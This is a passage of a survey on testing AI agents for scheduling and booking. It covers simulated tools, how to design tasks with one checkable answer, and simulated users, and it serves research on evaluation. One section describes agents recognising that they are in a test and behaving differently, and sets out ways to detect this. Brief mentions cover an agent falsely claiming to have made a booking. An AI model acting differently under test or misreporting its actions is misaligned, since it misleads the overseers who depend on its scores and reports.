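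Changing the simulator affected agents' rankings less than their scores. Of 28 pairs of agents, 24 ranked in the same order with Gemini 3 Flash as with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and the other four pairs were all agents in the middle of the ranking. A simulated world may therefore be enough to show which of two agents is much better, but the percentage score means little without the simulator's name.

### How often simulators get the state wrong

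Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured simulator errors directly. They took 400 tool calls from 167 coded environments, so they knew the correct reply and new state for each. They gave seven models the complete current state, the call and the tool's code, and asked for the reply and a list of changes to the state. This is easier than simulating a whole run, because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the state from earlier calls and its mistakes don't carry over to later ones.

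When a call should have changed nothing, the models got the state right 99% to 100% of the time. When it should have changed something, they were right only 10% to 23% of the time. The number of changes mattered a great deal, though not in a straight line:

| Changes the call should make | Calls where the new state was entirely right |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
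| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive changes. For example, one call makes ten nearly identical changes to block out ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar. Five different changes are harder, and an ordinary booking could easily need that many if it updates the room, the reservation list, the user's account, a log and a timestamp.

The agent often has no way to notice these errors, because the reply it reads can be correct even when the state is wrong. On calls with three or more changes where the state was wrong, four of the models still gave an exactly correct reply 50% to 64% of the time.

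These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. A single wrong field counts as a failure, and some fields hold timestamps that no model could predict from the information it had. All seven models failed one example with five changes at least partly for that reason, and an ordinary program could fill in the timestamp instead. The models in the main comparison also had their reasoning modes switched off, and stronger models have come out since. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for this job did better than all seven on calls with up to four changes, but it was right only 2% of the time on calls with five.

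### Giving the simulator a memory

Several groups have tried to make simulators more consistent. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) puts earlier calls and replies in the simulator's prompt so that it can answer equivalent calls the same way. *Gecko* (2026) adds one component to check each call's arguments and another to track the state. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a commercial system that, instead of using a database, gives the simulator a partial starting state and rules for keeping its replies consistent.

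*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by keeping the state outside the language model. Its system, Trace2Env, first turns recordings of a real environment into a reference book of that environment's rules and typical replies. During a run, it also keeps an explicit record of the current state. For each call, a language model proposes a reply and a list of changes to the record. A program tries the changes on a copy, checks them against the rules, and saves them only if they pass.

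The researchers tested Trace2Env on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An agent played 100 tasks in a simulated version of the game, and the researchers then repeated its actions in the real one. With an ordinary prompted simulator, the agent succeeded in 97% of the simulated tasks, but only 3% of the tasks succeeded on replay. With Trace2Env, the figures were 88% and 85%. The same agent succeeded 93% of the time when it played the real game from the start. In one example, the prompted simulator accepted a "put" command that the real game doesn't support, and the agent continued as if it had put the object down.

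ALFWorld is an extreme case, since one invalid command can ruin a whole run. In a science game, the ordinary simulator's success rate fell from 92.5% to 45% on replay, and Trace2Env's fell from 87.5% to 60%. The explicit record doesn't explain all of Trace2Env's advantage. In a separate test of predicting single replies, the average score out of 100 was 69.5 for plain prompting, 70.8 with state-keeping but no reference book, and 75.9 with both. An explicit record has less chance to help with a single reply than over a long run, but the gain from adding the reference book shows that knowledge of how the real environment behaves matters too.

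Factual accuracy may matter less when simulated tools are used for training. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent learning to use a weather tool needs to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the reply correctly, but that it doesn't matter whether it rained in Seattle. That seems right for lookups. But they too require the replies to be consistent, which is the hard part of simulating bookings. In a test, a wrong state also produces a wrong score.

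### Real applications with a prepared starting state

The remaining option is to let the agent use real software but control its contents. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give agents a working calendar, email, reminders, notes, files, a browser and a terminal. They object to tests that replace a calendar with a generated calendar file and an inbox with text files, because these can miss permission problems and other errors that real applications produce.

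Here, a language model writes each task along with a guide to building its starting state. To check that the state is repeatable, a second model rebuilds it twice from scratch and compares the two versions, including the calendars, reminders, notes and email. If the versions differ, or the task fails other checks, the task goes back for repair. Tasks needed 2.67 rounds of repair on average.

Each finished task cost $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to build. A run took 3 to 15 minutes and cost $0.17 to $6.55, depending on the model. Liang and colleagues ran tasks one at a time so that they wouldn't interfere with each other's calendars and email. They mostly ran each of the 40 tasks once per model. Running every task five times on all 11 models would take 5 to 23 days without a break.

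They found missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to real tools in 95.4% of the unsuccessful runs. This fits their argument that working with real applications is hard. But they didn't run the same tasks on mock versions, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difficulty a mock would have hidden. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) uses real tools on a much larger scale, with 604 tools across 32 applications.

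For scheduling and booking, a mixture is probably best. Code should handle anything the agent can change, because language models make the most mistakes there and recordings don't work. A fixed snapshot can supply train times and opening hours. A language model is a reasonable stand-in for rarely used lookup tools, provided the tester saves its replies. Running a small set of the same tasks on real software can then show whether the simulation has missed something important.

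### How far the results carry over

The most useful comparison would have the same agents attempt the same tasks on a simulated service and on the live one. The Lark study compares individual replies, not agents' scores. Tang, Deng and colleagues compared scores, but their simulated tools were not copies of the real ones. Their larger model got 70.0% on ten simulated tools and 61.4% on 11 real ones, while GPT-3.5 got 75.0% and 72.8%. The real tools may have been harder, and they mostly looked up information, such as public holidays and facts about fruit, so the result is weak evidence about bookings.

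Long and colleagues' replay method would be a practical way to fill this gap. A tester could take the calls from successful simulated runs and repeat them on a live test account with matching data. Some replays would fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, such as the live service giving an event a different ID. An agent running live might also have recovered from an unexpected reply that makes a replay fail. The share of replays that succeed is therefore a cautious estimate of how well the agent would do.

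Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose borrowing from robotics, where researchers have long trained robots in simulation. They sort the differences between simulated and real settings by the parts of the formal model from the first section. In a calendar test, for example, the real tool might return longer replies (observations), require an extra argument (actions) or take a minute to show a new booking (transitions), and the user might care about something that the checker ignores (rewards).

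*AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses the same division to test 22 kinds of disturbance, including misleading tool descriptions and unreliable tools. It finds that the resulting gap is "large and uneven" and that larger models don't reliably close it. The test uses 199 altered single-turn samples from existing benchmarks, so it shows that agents are sensitive to these disturbances but not how often they would meet them in a real service. Simulated users add another gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures it by comparing 31 simulated users with 451 people.

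An agent might also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. This can happen even with accurate tools or real applications if their contents look invented. For example, a calendar may contain only the five appointments that matter to the task, or an inbox may have no junk mail. The agent might then take more care than usual, or take more risks because nobody would be harmed. In both cases, its score would be a poor guide to its behaviour with a real account.

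Testers can search the transcripts for remarks that the setting is a test, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. A more direct check is to keep the simulated world the same and change one sentence of the instructions, so that some runs describe the accounts as simulated and others don't. If the agent deletes appointments or skips confirmations more often in one version, its behaviour depends on what it has been told about the stakes. If it behaves the same in both, it may still have recognised the test each time, so testers would also need to compare its behaviour with closely supervised runs on real accounts.

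## Writing tasks that have one checkable result

If a request allows several good outcomes and the answer key contains only one, some agents will lose marks for completing the task correctly in a different way. The tester can prevent this by writing tasks with a single correct outcome or by putting every acceptable outcome in the key. Both are harder than they sound because the task's writer usually has one solution in mind and easily overlooks the others.

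### Counting the answers to a room request

The student in the first section needed a room that had a screen and fit six people, at a time when the advisor was free. In this version, the student wants the room for one hour between 14:00 and 16:00. Bookings start on the hour or half hour, so this one can start at 14:00, 14:30 or 15:00. With five rooms, there are 15 possible bookings. The advisor is in a meeting until 14:45, and somebody else has room D from 15:00 to 16:00.

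| Room | Seats | Screen | 14:00 | 14:30 | 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Yes | Too small | Too small | Too small |
| B | 4 | No | Too small | Too small | Too small |
| C | 6 | No | No screen | No screen | No screen |
| D | 6 | Yes | Advisor busy | Advisor busy | Already booked |
| E | 8 | Yes | Advisor busy | Advisor busy | Correct |

Three rooms have enough seats, which leaves nine possible bookings. Two of those rooms have a screen, which leaves six. The advisor's meeting rules out the first two starting times, so only rooms D and E at 15:00 remain. The existing booking rules out D, leaving E at 15:00 as the only valid choice.

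Without that existing booking, D and E are both correct. A key that lists only E would fail half the correct runs if agents chose each room equally often. Real agents probably wouldn't, which makes the error worse, because an agent that always takes the smallest suitable room would score zero and one that always takes the largest would score 100%, although both did what the student asked.

A task writer can also check that the task tests each condition by removing the conditions one at a time and counting the possible answers. An agent that forgets about the screen has two candidates at 15:00, C and E, so it could pass by luck half the time. One that never opens the advisor's calendar has four candidates: D at 14:00, and E at any of the three times. (D isn't available at 14:30 because the hour would run into the existing booking.) If C were also taken at 15:00, an agent that forgot the screen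 would still choose E, so the task wouldn't test that requirement.

A short program can count the valid answers by checking every room and time against every condition. If it finds two, the designer can add a condition, state a preference or include both in the answer key. If it finds none, the request is impossible, which can also make a useful task.

### Building the world backwards from the answer

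StuLife prevents a task from having a second correct answer by building the reservation system's list of free slots around the one in the answer key. Only that slot meets every stated and implied requirement, and the others are distractors. For the room puzzle, the system would start with room E at 15:00 and might add room C, which has no screen, at the same time and room D at 14:00, when the advisor is busy.

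Cai and colleagues use the same approach for course registration. They start with the student's intended timetable and the available priority passes, then set the courses' popularity scores to match. A course that should need the S-Pass gets a score of 95 or more, and one that should need an A-Pass gets a score from 85 to 94, which is too high for a B-Pass.

The popularity scores have to match the supply of passes exactly. Suppose the student wants eight courses and has one S-Pass, two A-Passes and unlimited B-Passes. If one course has a popularity of 97, two have 92 and 88, and the other five are below 85, there is only one way to get into all eight. But if the 88 drops to 80, one A-Pass is spare. The student can use it on any of the six courses below 85 or on none, so seven different assignments produce the same timetable. An answer key that also specifies the passes would reject six of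 them.

For walking tasks, the answer key and the agent's map tool both use Dijkstra's algorithm, so they break ties between equally good routes in the same way. But an error in the shared code won't show up in the scores, because the key and the tool will agree on the wrong route. The request must also fix the order of any stops. One sample request tells the student to pass the Student Union and then the Engineering Building "in that specific order". Without such a rule, a student could visit three stops in six different orders.

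In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build shopping tasks in a similar way. They start with a set of items on a theme, such as clothes and shoes for a spring trip, and add the customer's requirements, such as a minimum rating. Then they add complications that the agent can discover only by using its tools. For example, a cart that looks more expensive may become the cheapest once the agent applies the coupons. Finally, a program adjusts the products in the database until exactly one best solution exists. Other carts may meet the customer's requirements, so the agent has to know what "best" means, such as the lowest total price.

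### What a single answer costs

Real choices rarely have one right answer. On most afternoons several rooms would do, and a good assistant would pick the nearest or leave the big one for a bigger group. A task with only one solution can't test this judgement. It also can't catch an agent that always takes the first option that fits, because there is never a better one further down the list.

Cai and colleagues built StuLife's campus to test whether agents learn from experience, but rearranging it around each task also limits what agents can learn. In a real library, a student might learn over a term that seats with power outlets run out by mid-morning. In StuLife, a seat in the relevant library is free because the current task requires it, so an agent that studied the pattern would learn only about the generator.

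Requiring a single correct answer can also lead to odd requests. In one sample task, a professor wants a five-minute chat with the student but asks for a three-hour room booking, saying the room will be useful for other work afterwards. The booking is probably this long because a five-minute meeting would fit into many gaps in the two calendars, while a three-hour one leaves only one correct answer.

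A designer could instead generate the world once, with realistic patterns of bookings, and then search it for requests that happen to have only one answer. This takes longer and means discarding many candidate requests, but the world stays the same whatever the agent is doing. Gaia2 is closer to this approach, since its annotators explore a finished simulated phone and write tasks to fit what they find.

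### Accepting more than one outcome

The other solution is to keep the choice and accept more than one result. Liang and colleagues define success as reaching any state in a set of acceptable final states. Each of these states must also preserve whatever the agent should have left alone. For the room puzzle without the existing booking, the set would contain one state with D booked at 15:00 and another with E booked at that time, each with a calendar entry that matches the room.

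Listing every acceptable state is practical for a room booking but not for a holiday. The travel tasks in *DeepPlanning* each draw on an average of 7,708 database records, and many itineraries could satisfy the traveller. Zhang and colleagues therefore check plans against rules instead of comparing them with a single correct plan. Each of the traveller's requirements becomes a check in code, such as whether the flight leaves after 7:00. Another 21 checks test whether the plan is feasible, including whether it fits opening hours and whether the costs add up.

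Rules accept good plans that the task writer didn't anticipate, but they also accept bad plans that break an unwritten requirement. For most scheduling and booking tasks, a program can find all the acceptable outcomes by brute force, and a full list seems better than a contrived single answer or a loose rule. Single-answer tasks are still useful for testing one skill, such as reading the advisor's calendar.

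### Finding the ambiguity that the author missed

Even when the simulated environment allows only one answer, the request may leave out details needed to reach it. This is a particular risk in τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer. If the model's instructions don't mention a preferred payment method, it may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next. The final databases then differ even though the agent made no mistake.

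Yao and colleagues prevent this by putting the customer's preferences in the instructions. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she can't do both. Her instructions say she would choose whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the return is the only correct change to the database.

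It is hard to anticipate every such choice, so Yao and colleagues wrote their tasks in a loop:

1. They drafted the customer's instructions.
2. They ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on the task.
3. They read the transcript and rewrote whatever had left a choice open.
4. They repeated this until they were sure that no ambiguity remained.

They could also copy the agent's actions and correct them to make the answer key, which was easier than writing one from scratch. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with the same agent and inspected every task with a zero or low success rate.

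Checking for low success rates won't find every ambiguous task. If two rooms are correct and the answer key lists only one, an agent that chooses evenly between them will succeed about half the time, and the task will look moderately difficult. Comparing the final states of the failed runs also helps. If nearly all of those runs end with room D booked at 15:00, the key is probably missing an answer.

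Yao and colleagues acknowledge that testing with one agent introduces bias. If GPT-4 Turbo always interprets a vague phrase the same way, its runs agree and the vagueness goes unnoticed, but another model may interpret the phrase differently and fail. In a sample of 40 failed GPT-4o runs, they still traced four to typos or ambiguity in the instructions, which they then fixed.

Gaia2 relies on people to find ambiguity. *ARE* describes four annotators working on each scenario:

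1. Annotator A writes the request and a solution, in the form of a graph showing the necessary write actions and which ones must come before others.
2. Annotator B sees only the request, solves it independently and can reword it if it is ambiguous.
3. Annotator C does the same without seeing either earlier solution.
4. Annotator D compares the three solutions. If they disagree, D can reject the scenario or make the request more specific.

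If a request has two equally good answers and each annotator picks one at random, all three will agree a quarter of the time, and D will see a disagreement in the other three quarters. People don't choose at random, though, and if all three prefer the smallest suitable room, the second answer will go unnoticed. Forty runs of an agent are much cheaper than three human solutions, but people may notice interpretations that one model never tries, so it is worth using both. The Gaia2 team also ran models on the finished scenarios, rechecked those that no model solved, and found several broken ones.

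The resulting requests can sound a little legalistic. "Which city do most of my friends live in?" leaves open who counts as a friend and what to do about a tie. The Gaia2 version defines a friend as any contact with whom the user has had at least one one-to-one chat, and breaks ties by taking the first city alphabetically. Requests also need to make clear which app to use. The phone has two messaging apps, and an agent that sends the right text through the wrong one fails because the checker treats no two write actions as equivalent. Froger and colleagues tell annotators to be precise while keeping requests realistic and not giving away the solution. These aims conflict because each added detail makes a request easier to mark but less like something a person would say.

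### When the right result is to ask or refuse

If the advisor's meeting in the room puzzle runs until 15:15, no booking works. The agent should then leave the booking list and calendar unchanged and send a message explaining the problem. Tests need tasks like this because booking E at 15:00 anyway is worse than doing nothing, but the designer has to decide exactly what the agent should do instead.

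| Problem | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A cab request with no pickup location (Gaia2) | No ride, and a question about the location |
| Impossible request | An item that is out of stock (Gaia2) | No order, and a message saying so |
| Forbidden request | A flight change on a basic-economy ticket (τ-bench) | No flight change, an explanation and an offer of any permitted alternative |
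| Partial conflict | A series of events, one of which clashes with another (Gaia2) | The other events added, and a message about the clash |

The guidelines for Gaia2 cover the last case with a general rule that the agent should complete every clear step and then report what is ambiguous or impossible. In one scenario, the user wants a one-hour yoga event at 18:00 on each of six days in October and adds, "Ask me in case there are conflicts." If a dinner clashes with the third event, the agent should add the other five and report the clash. An agent that asks before adding anything would presumably fail, because these scenarios have only one turn and nobody would answer. Some users would prefer to be asked first, since they might move the whole series to 19:00. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, but the annotators need one to write an answer key.

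Froger and colleagues also require the request to tell the agent to report problems, because people differ in how often they want an assistant to interrupt them. This makes the scoring fairer, but the agent then only has to notice and report the clash, without judging whether it is worth mentioning. Even with this help, agents found the ambiguous scenarios hard. *ARE* gives GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, a success rate of 69% on scenarios that mostly require carrying out a series of changes and 52% on ambiguous ones. Claude Sonnet 4's rates were 58% and 24%. The two groups contain different tasks, so ambiguity may not explain the whole difference.

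Designers can produce unclear requests in bulk by deleting details from clear ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does this to half the tasks in two existing tests and gives the agent a `request_clarification` action. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the deleted details include colours and materials, leaving only the type of product and the price limit. In ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, an instruction may become "put a mug somewhere". The answer key is simple to produce because the designer knows which requests are missing details. But a missing detail makes a question necessary only if the agent can't reasonably choose for itself, and an agent that puts the mug on the nearest shelf has arguably done what the request said.

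It is better to decide on the correct behaviour before writing the request. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026), which describes a method for generating tasks for agents to learn from, gives each shop task an expected outcome of "fulfill" or "refuse". It also labels the rule at stake, such as the limit of one change per order, and what makes the conversation difficult, such as a customer's false claim. For tasks in a car, one expected behaviour is to use the user's preferences to resolve the request, since some vague requests have a definite answer elsewhere in the simulated world. If the student has written "smallest room that fits" in their notes, an agent choosing between D and E should look there instead of asking.

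When a task's key is an unchanged world, an agent that never does anything will match it. The remedy is to pair requests the agent should refuse with nearly identical ones it should carry out. In the room puzzle, for example, moving the end of the advisor's meeting from 14:45 to 15:15 changes the correct result from a booking to a refusal. An agent that always books or always refuses will fail one of the two versions, so an agent has to read the calendar to pass both reliably.

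### What a language model can write and what code should fix

A language model is good at making a request sound like a person wrote it. It can safely invent the greeting, the tone and the reason for the meeting, because the correct answer doesn't depend on them. Code should set the times, rooms, prices and addresses and compute the answer key from them, so that it can recompute the key if someone moves a meeting. A model that wrote the calendar and the answer key separately might update only one of them.

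StuLife separates a task's wording from its answer most strictly in its email tasks. The model that writes a club or advisor request must use placeholders such as `<recipient>` and `<subject>`, and code fills in the real text afterwards. An email counts as correct only if its recipient, subject and body match the answer key word for word, so if the model changed a subject line even slightly while writing the request, the task would be impossible to pass.

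The wording can still change the answer if the model omits a requirement. If it leaves "with a screen" out of the room request, C and E are both correct at 15:00. For library requests, Cai and colleagues therefore tell the model to check that it has included every requirement, put the booking's date and time in the same clause, and make clear that the student needs only one seat, even when a roommate is coming too. A tester can also give the finished request to a second model, ask it to list the requirements, and have a program compare that list with the original data.

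Tone can also make a request ambiguous. The instructions for course-selection requests tell the model to make suggestions, such as "perhaps it's a better option?", instead of giving orders, but the answer key requires every suggested change. The model also writes a plain to-do list of the changes, but an agent that saw only the suggestions could reasonably decline some of them and fail.

Code can't compute the answers to some questions. Cai and colleagues had a language model write the questions and answers for StuLife's courses and then check the answers. They also gave the model only the key points of each course and revised by hand any question it couldn't answer consistently. This finds questions that are unclear or unsupported by the course, but a model may repeat its own mistakes when it checks its work.

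For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write a program that generated the database entries, then corrected the program's minor bugs by hand. A short program is much easier to check than thousands of orders.

Liang and colleagues give the model the most responsibility. It writes the request, the answer key and the program that checks the result, so a misreading of the calendar could end up in all three. A second model validates each task without trying to solve it, although independent solutions expose extra answers in τ-bench and Gaia2. People review the answer key and instructions of every accepted task, which is feasible for 40 tasks but would be slow for 1,000.

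Generating a task's facts with code guarantees that they are consistent, but they can still be implausible. In one of StuLife's sample tasks, a nanotechnology club books the Weight Room at the recreation centre for a seminar. In another, a professor reserves the "Lobby & Cafe" to set up an experiment. An agent could sensibly ask whether the club meant a different room, but the answer key doesn't allow for that question. A rule in the generator that matches each kind of event to suitable rooms would prevent most of these mismatches, and a person reading a few dozen finished requests would probably catch the rest.

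## Simulating the person who makes the request

An agent can check a doubtful request, such as a club asking for the Weight Room for its seminar, only if someone is there to answer. In τ-bench, ToolSandbox and several newer tests, a second language model plays the user. This model also makes mistakes, and some of them affect the agent's score.

### When a task needs a second party

A task needs a user who can reply when the request leaves something out, when the agent needs permission, or when the agent's findings might change what the user wants. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks built around such situations in a simulated world of nine everyday apps. In one task, the user wants a workout note attached to an email, but the notes app holds both a "workout plan" and a "workout motivation". In another, the user gives an email address that doesn't exist. The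 user's answer may also change the task, for example if the user decides to keep the old shirt after hearing that the larger one is out of stock.

GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of these tasks. It completed 78.1% when Chen and colleagues put all the user's answers in its prompt, and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer. So the tasks depend on the user's answers, and much of the difficulty is in noticing that a question is necessary. In failed runs, agents asked only about 40% of the questions they needed to.

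*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Apple's successor to ToolSandbox, adds images. In some scenarios the user switches goals midway, and in others the user misdescribes something in a picture and the agent has to notice the mistake.

### A customer with a hidden instruction

In τ-bench, the agent never sees the simulated user's instructions. The instructions for Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle in the previous section, also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". After each message from the agent, the model playing her reads the conversation so far and writes a reply. It can't see the agent's tool calls or their results. It ends the run by sending a fixed stop signal when it judges the conversation finished.

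Hiding the tool calls is realistic and useful, because the simulated user can't correct an agent that falsely claims to have made a booking. But the simulated user can still affect the score through the stop signal. If the simulated user stops the conversation just after the agent asks "Shall I go ahead?", the agent never gets to make the change. Sierra's announcement of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, lists ending too early and leaving out constraints among the common faults that an audit of its simulated users found.

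For the room request, the hidden instruction might say that the student needs six seats and a screen and would accept a larger room. It should also say that the student doesn't know when the advisor is free. Otherwise, the model playing the student may make up a time if the agent asks.

### How often the simulated user gets it wrong

Lu and colleagues measured this problem in ToolSandbox. They hand-labelled 1,032 transcripts in which GPT-4o played both the user and the agent, and compared three prompts for the simulated user. The first gave only the user's goal. The second added a "knowledge boundary", which states what the user does and doesn't know, including part of the expected result. The third also included example dialogues.

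| Simulated user's prompt | Invented facts | Broke instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| Goal and knowledge boundary | 7.75% | 3.88% |
| Goal, knowledge boundary and examples | 6.97% | 0.77% |

The knowledge boundary reduced invention the most, while the examples did more to keep the model to its instructions. The evidence may be weaker than it looks, because the 1,032 scenarios appear to be 129 basic ones in eight versions each, and all six percentages correspond to multiples of eight transcripts. If the labels cover only 129 distinct conversations, the 0.77% represents a single conversation.

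With the full prompt, the total error rate over four repeats was 8.02% for GPT-4o as the agent, 7.78% for Claude 3 Opus and 8.07% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Errors at this rate affect absolute scores more than rankings. Suppose the simulated user spoils a share e of runs and the agent fails all of those. An agent that would otherwise succeed with probability p then scores (1 − e)p. If e is 0.08, agents that would otherwise score 60% and 50% score 55.2% and 46.0%, so their order doesn't change. The order would reverse only if the simulated user spoiled more than 23% of the better agent's runs and only 8% of the other's.

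Even if a simulated user makes mistakes equally often with every agent, those mistakes may not harm every agent equally. If the user invents an order number, an agent that looks it up may recover, while one that trusts the user fails. Mistakes can also help an agent, for example when the user gives away information the agent should have had to ask for.

### When the user has tools too

An agent handling requests for an airline or a shop can make every change itself, but one fixing a phone remotely has to ask the customer to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) models this by giving the simulated user 30 tools that inspect or change a mock phone, while the agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the user calls a tool and reports the result. Airplane mode likewise turns off only when the user calls the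 tool for it, even if the agent has asked for the change.

Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks with the agent controlling all the tools and reading a written summary of the problem, to measure how much working through another person lowers success. Having to guide the user lowered success by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1, to 34%, and by 25 points for o4-mini. Some of the drop came from the simulated user's mistakes and from the loss of the summary, which stated what would count as success, rather than from poor communication. Both models are now old. In a 2026 study, GPT-5.5 completed 83% to 97% of the same telecom tasks, depending on which model played the user.

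Some tasks gave the simulated user a persona, either a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones or a 64-year-old retired librarian who isn't. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. With no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so leaving out the persona doesn't make the user easy to help.

Tools also leave the simulated user less to invent, because code determines the phone's state. Annotators found errors by the simulated user in 47% of 100 airline conversations and 40% of 50 retail ones, but 16% of 50 telecom ones. Errors serious enough to prevent success occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. The retail and telecom figures for serious errors represent only six and three conversations, so the drop between them could be due to chance.

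Even with tools, a simulated user can claim to have done something it hasn't. In one example from *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), the user said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changed only the model playing the user. The average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Each combination ran only once per task, so some of the spread is noise, but on the shop tasks alone the spread was almost 30 points.

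They also had a language model check each conversation against the user's own instructions. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user had broken at least one instruction. The most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This changed the success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call. A test meant to measure whether an agent gathers information can therefore become easier without much change in the scores. The true fault rate may be higher, because the judge missed some faults. It passed 23 of the 54 telecom runs in which the user had skipped a necessary action.

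### Users who wander off or lose patience

Most simulated users are polite and stick to the subject. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated four kinds of difficult user. They tested five models, the strongest of them GPT-4.1-mini, on τ-bench and on 89 booking tasks adapted from MultiWOZ, an older collection of conversations about trains, taxis, hotels and restaurants. The last column gives the relative fall in success, averaged over all five models and both sets of tasks.

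| Behaviour | How the simulation produces it | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for unavailable services | Adds requests that the tools can't meet, such as a window seat | 12% |
| Going off on tangents | Adds remarks from a random persona, and complaints if the agent ignores them | 29% |
| Impatience | Becomes more likely to show anger after each failure or delay | 11% |
| Incomplete messages | Shortens messages drastically or cuts them off partway | 18% |

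Shim and colleagues reran any conversation in which the user never supplied everything the agent needed, so missing information doesn't explain the falls. Part of the explanation is their limit of 30 steps per run. Agents facing angry users apologised much more, which used up steps and sometimes provoked more anger. The weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, often ignored tangents and then ran out of steps dealing with the complaints. A real customer might allow more time or hang up sooner.

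GPT-4.1-mini held up best, falling from 45.5% to 39.5% on τ-bench when users went off on tangents, and to 33.8% when they were also impatient. Telling the simulated user to be difficult had much less effect in most combinations tested, so a tester who wants difficult users probably has to build the behaviour into the program.

### Simulated users compared with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It did better with most general-purpose models as the user, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones. As the user, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and very brief in 1.0%, while people were polite in 15.3% and very brief in 29.0%. People also complained when something went wrong, whereas simulated users were more likely to try another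 approach quietly.

The study combines behaviour, task outcomes and satisfaction ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The researchers tried to close the gap by prompting GPT-5-mini with a persona based on their findings, but its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers used the same five simulated runs both to sort the tasks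 by difficulty and to compare with the human results. An agent that fails a task five times out of five will often do better on a sixth try, whether the user is simulated or human.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that a test with only one simulated user would not show.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was at fault in 62.2% of the first group and 40.0% of the second. However, the participants in both studies were acting out requests that weren't their own. A crowd worker can misread the instructions and ask for the wrong item, while a real customer usually knows what they want to return. People with their own requests might therefore cause fewer failures of this kind, but they would also be less likely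 to describe their needs as neatly as the instructions do.

Models trained to play users may match people more closely than general-purpose models do. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agent success rates on τ-bench with a small trained model as the user differed from those with people by a weighted average of 6.9 points across levels of task difficulty, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. Success rates with separate groups of people in the 451-person study differed by 8.1 points on what seems to be the same measure. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that a simulator should reproduce which interactions fail and how, as well as matching success rates.

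Sounding human isn't enough either. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents, annotators picked the simulated user as the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users working with agents on things like web apps. Three earlier methods of grading simulators, including the one from *SWE-Together*, each caught only five or six. All three missed a user who favoured one agent, the kind of fault that changes rankings. Zhou and colleagues' own method caught all ten, but they also designed the faults.

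### Choosing between a fixed request, a script and a simulation

A fixed request is best when the simulated world contains everything the agent needs, as in the room puzzle with one free room. It adds no cost or randomness. It can also test whether an agent asks a necessary question, as long as the run ends once the agent asks it.

A scripted user sends prepared messages at set points. This works well for a planned change of mind, such as "Actually, make it Thursday" after the agent reports a booking. It works badly when the agent can choose what to ask, because the next line of the script may not answer the question.

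When the agent asks for missing details or permission, Chen and colleagues' simulated user works from a short list of questions and answers. It matches the agent's question to the list and replies in its own words, or deflects with something like "Please decide it yourself". A review of 312 replies found only four that were wrong. GPT-5.5's score ranged from 39.2% to 44.5% depending on which model simulated the user. That range is much smaller than the one Jain and Sandhu found, though Chen and colleagues used different tasks and fewer models. If the agent asks permission for something that isn't on the list, it could take "decide it yourself" as consent. For booking and cancelling, the simulated user should refuse unexpected requests for permission by default.

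A freer simulation is worth using when the conversation itself is part of the test, as in customer service. A cheaper model can be the better choice for simulating the user. In Jain and Sandhu's comparison, the open model Gemma 31B followed all its instructions 84.5% of the time and cost under 2 cents a run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all of them 77.8% of the time and cost about 18 cents. It is also worth repeating the test with a second model as the user to see whether the ranking of agents changes.

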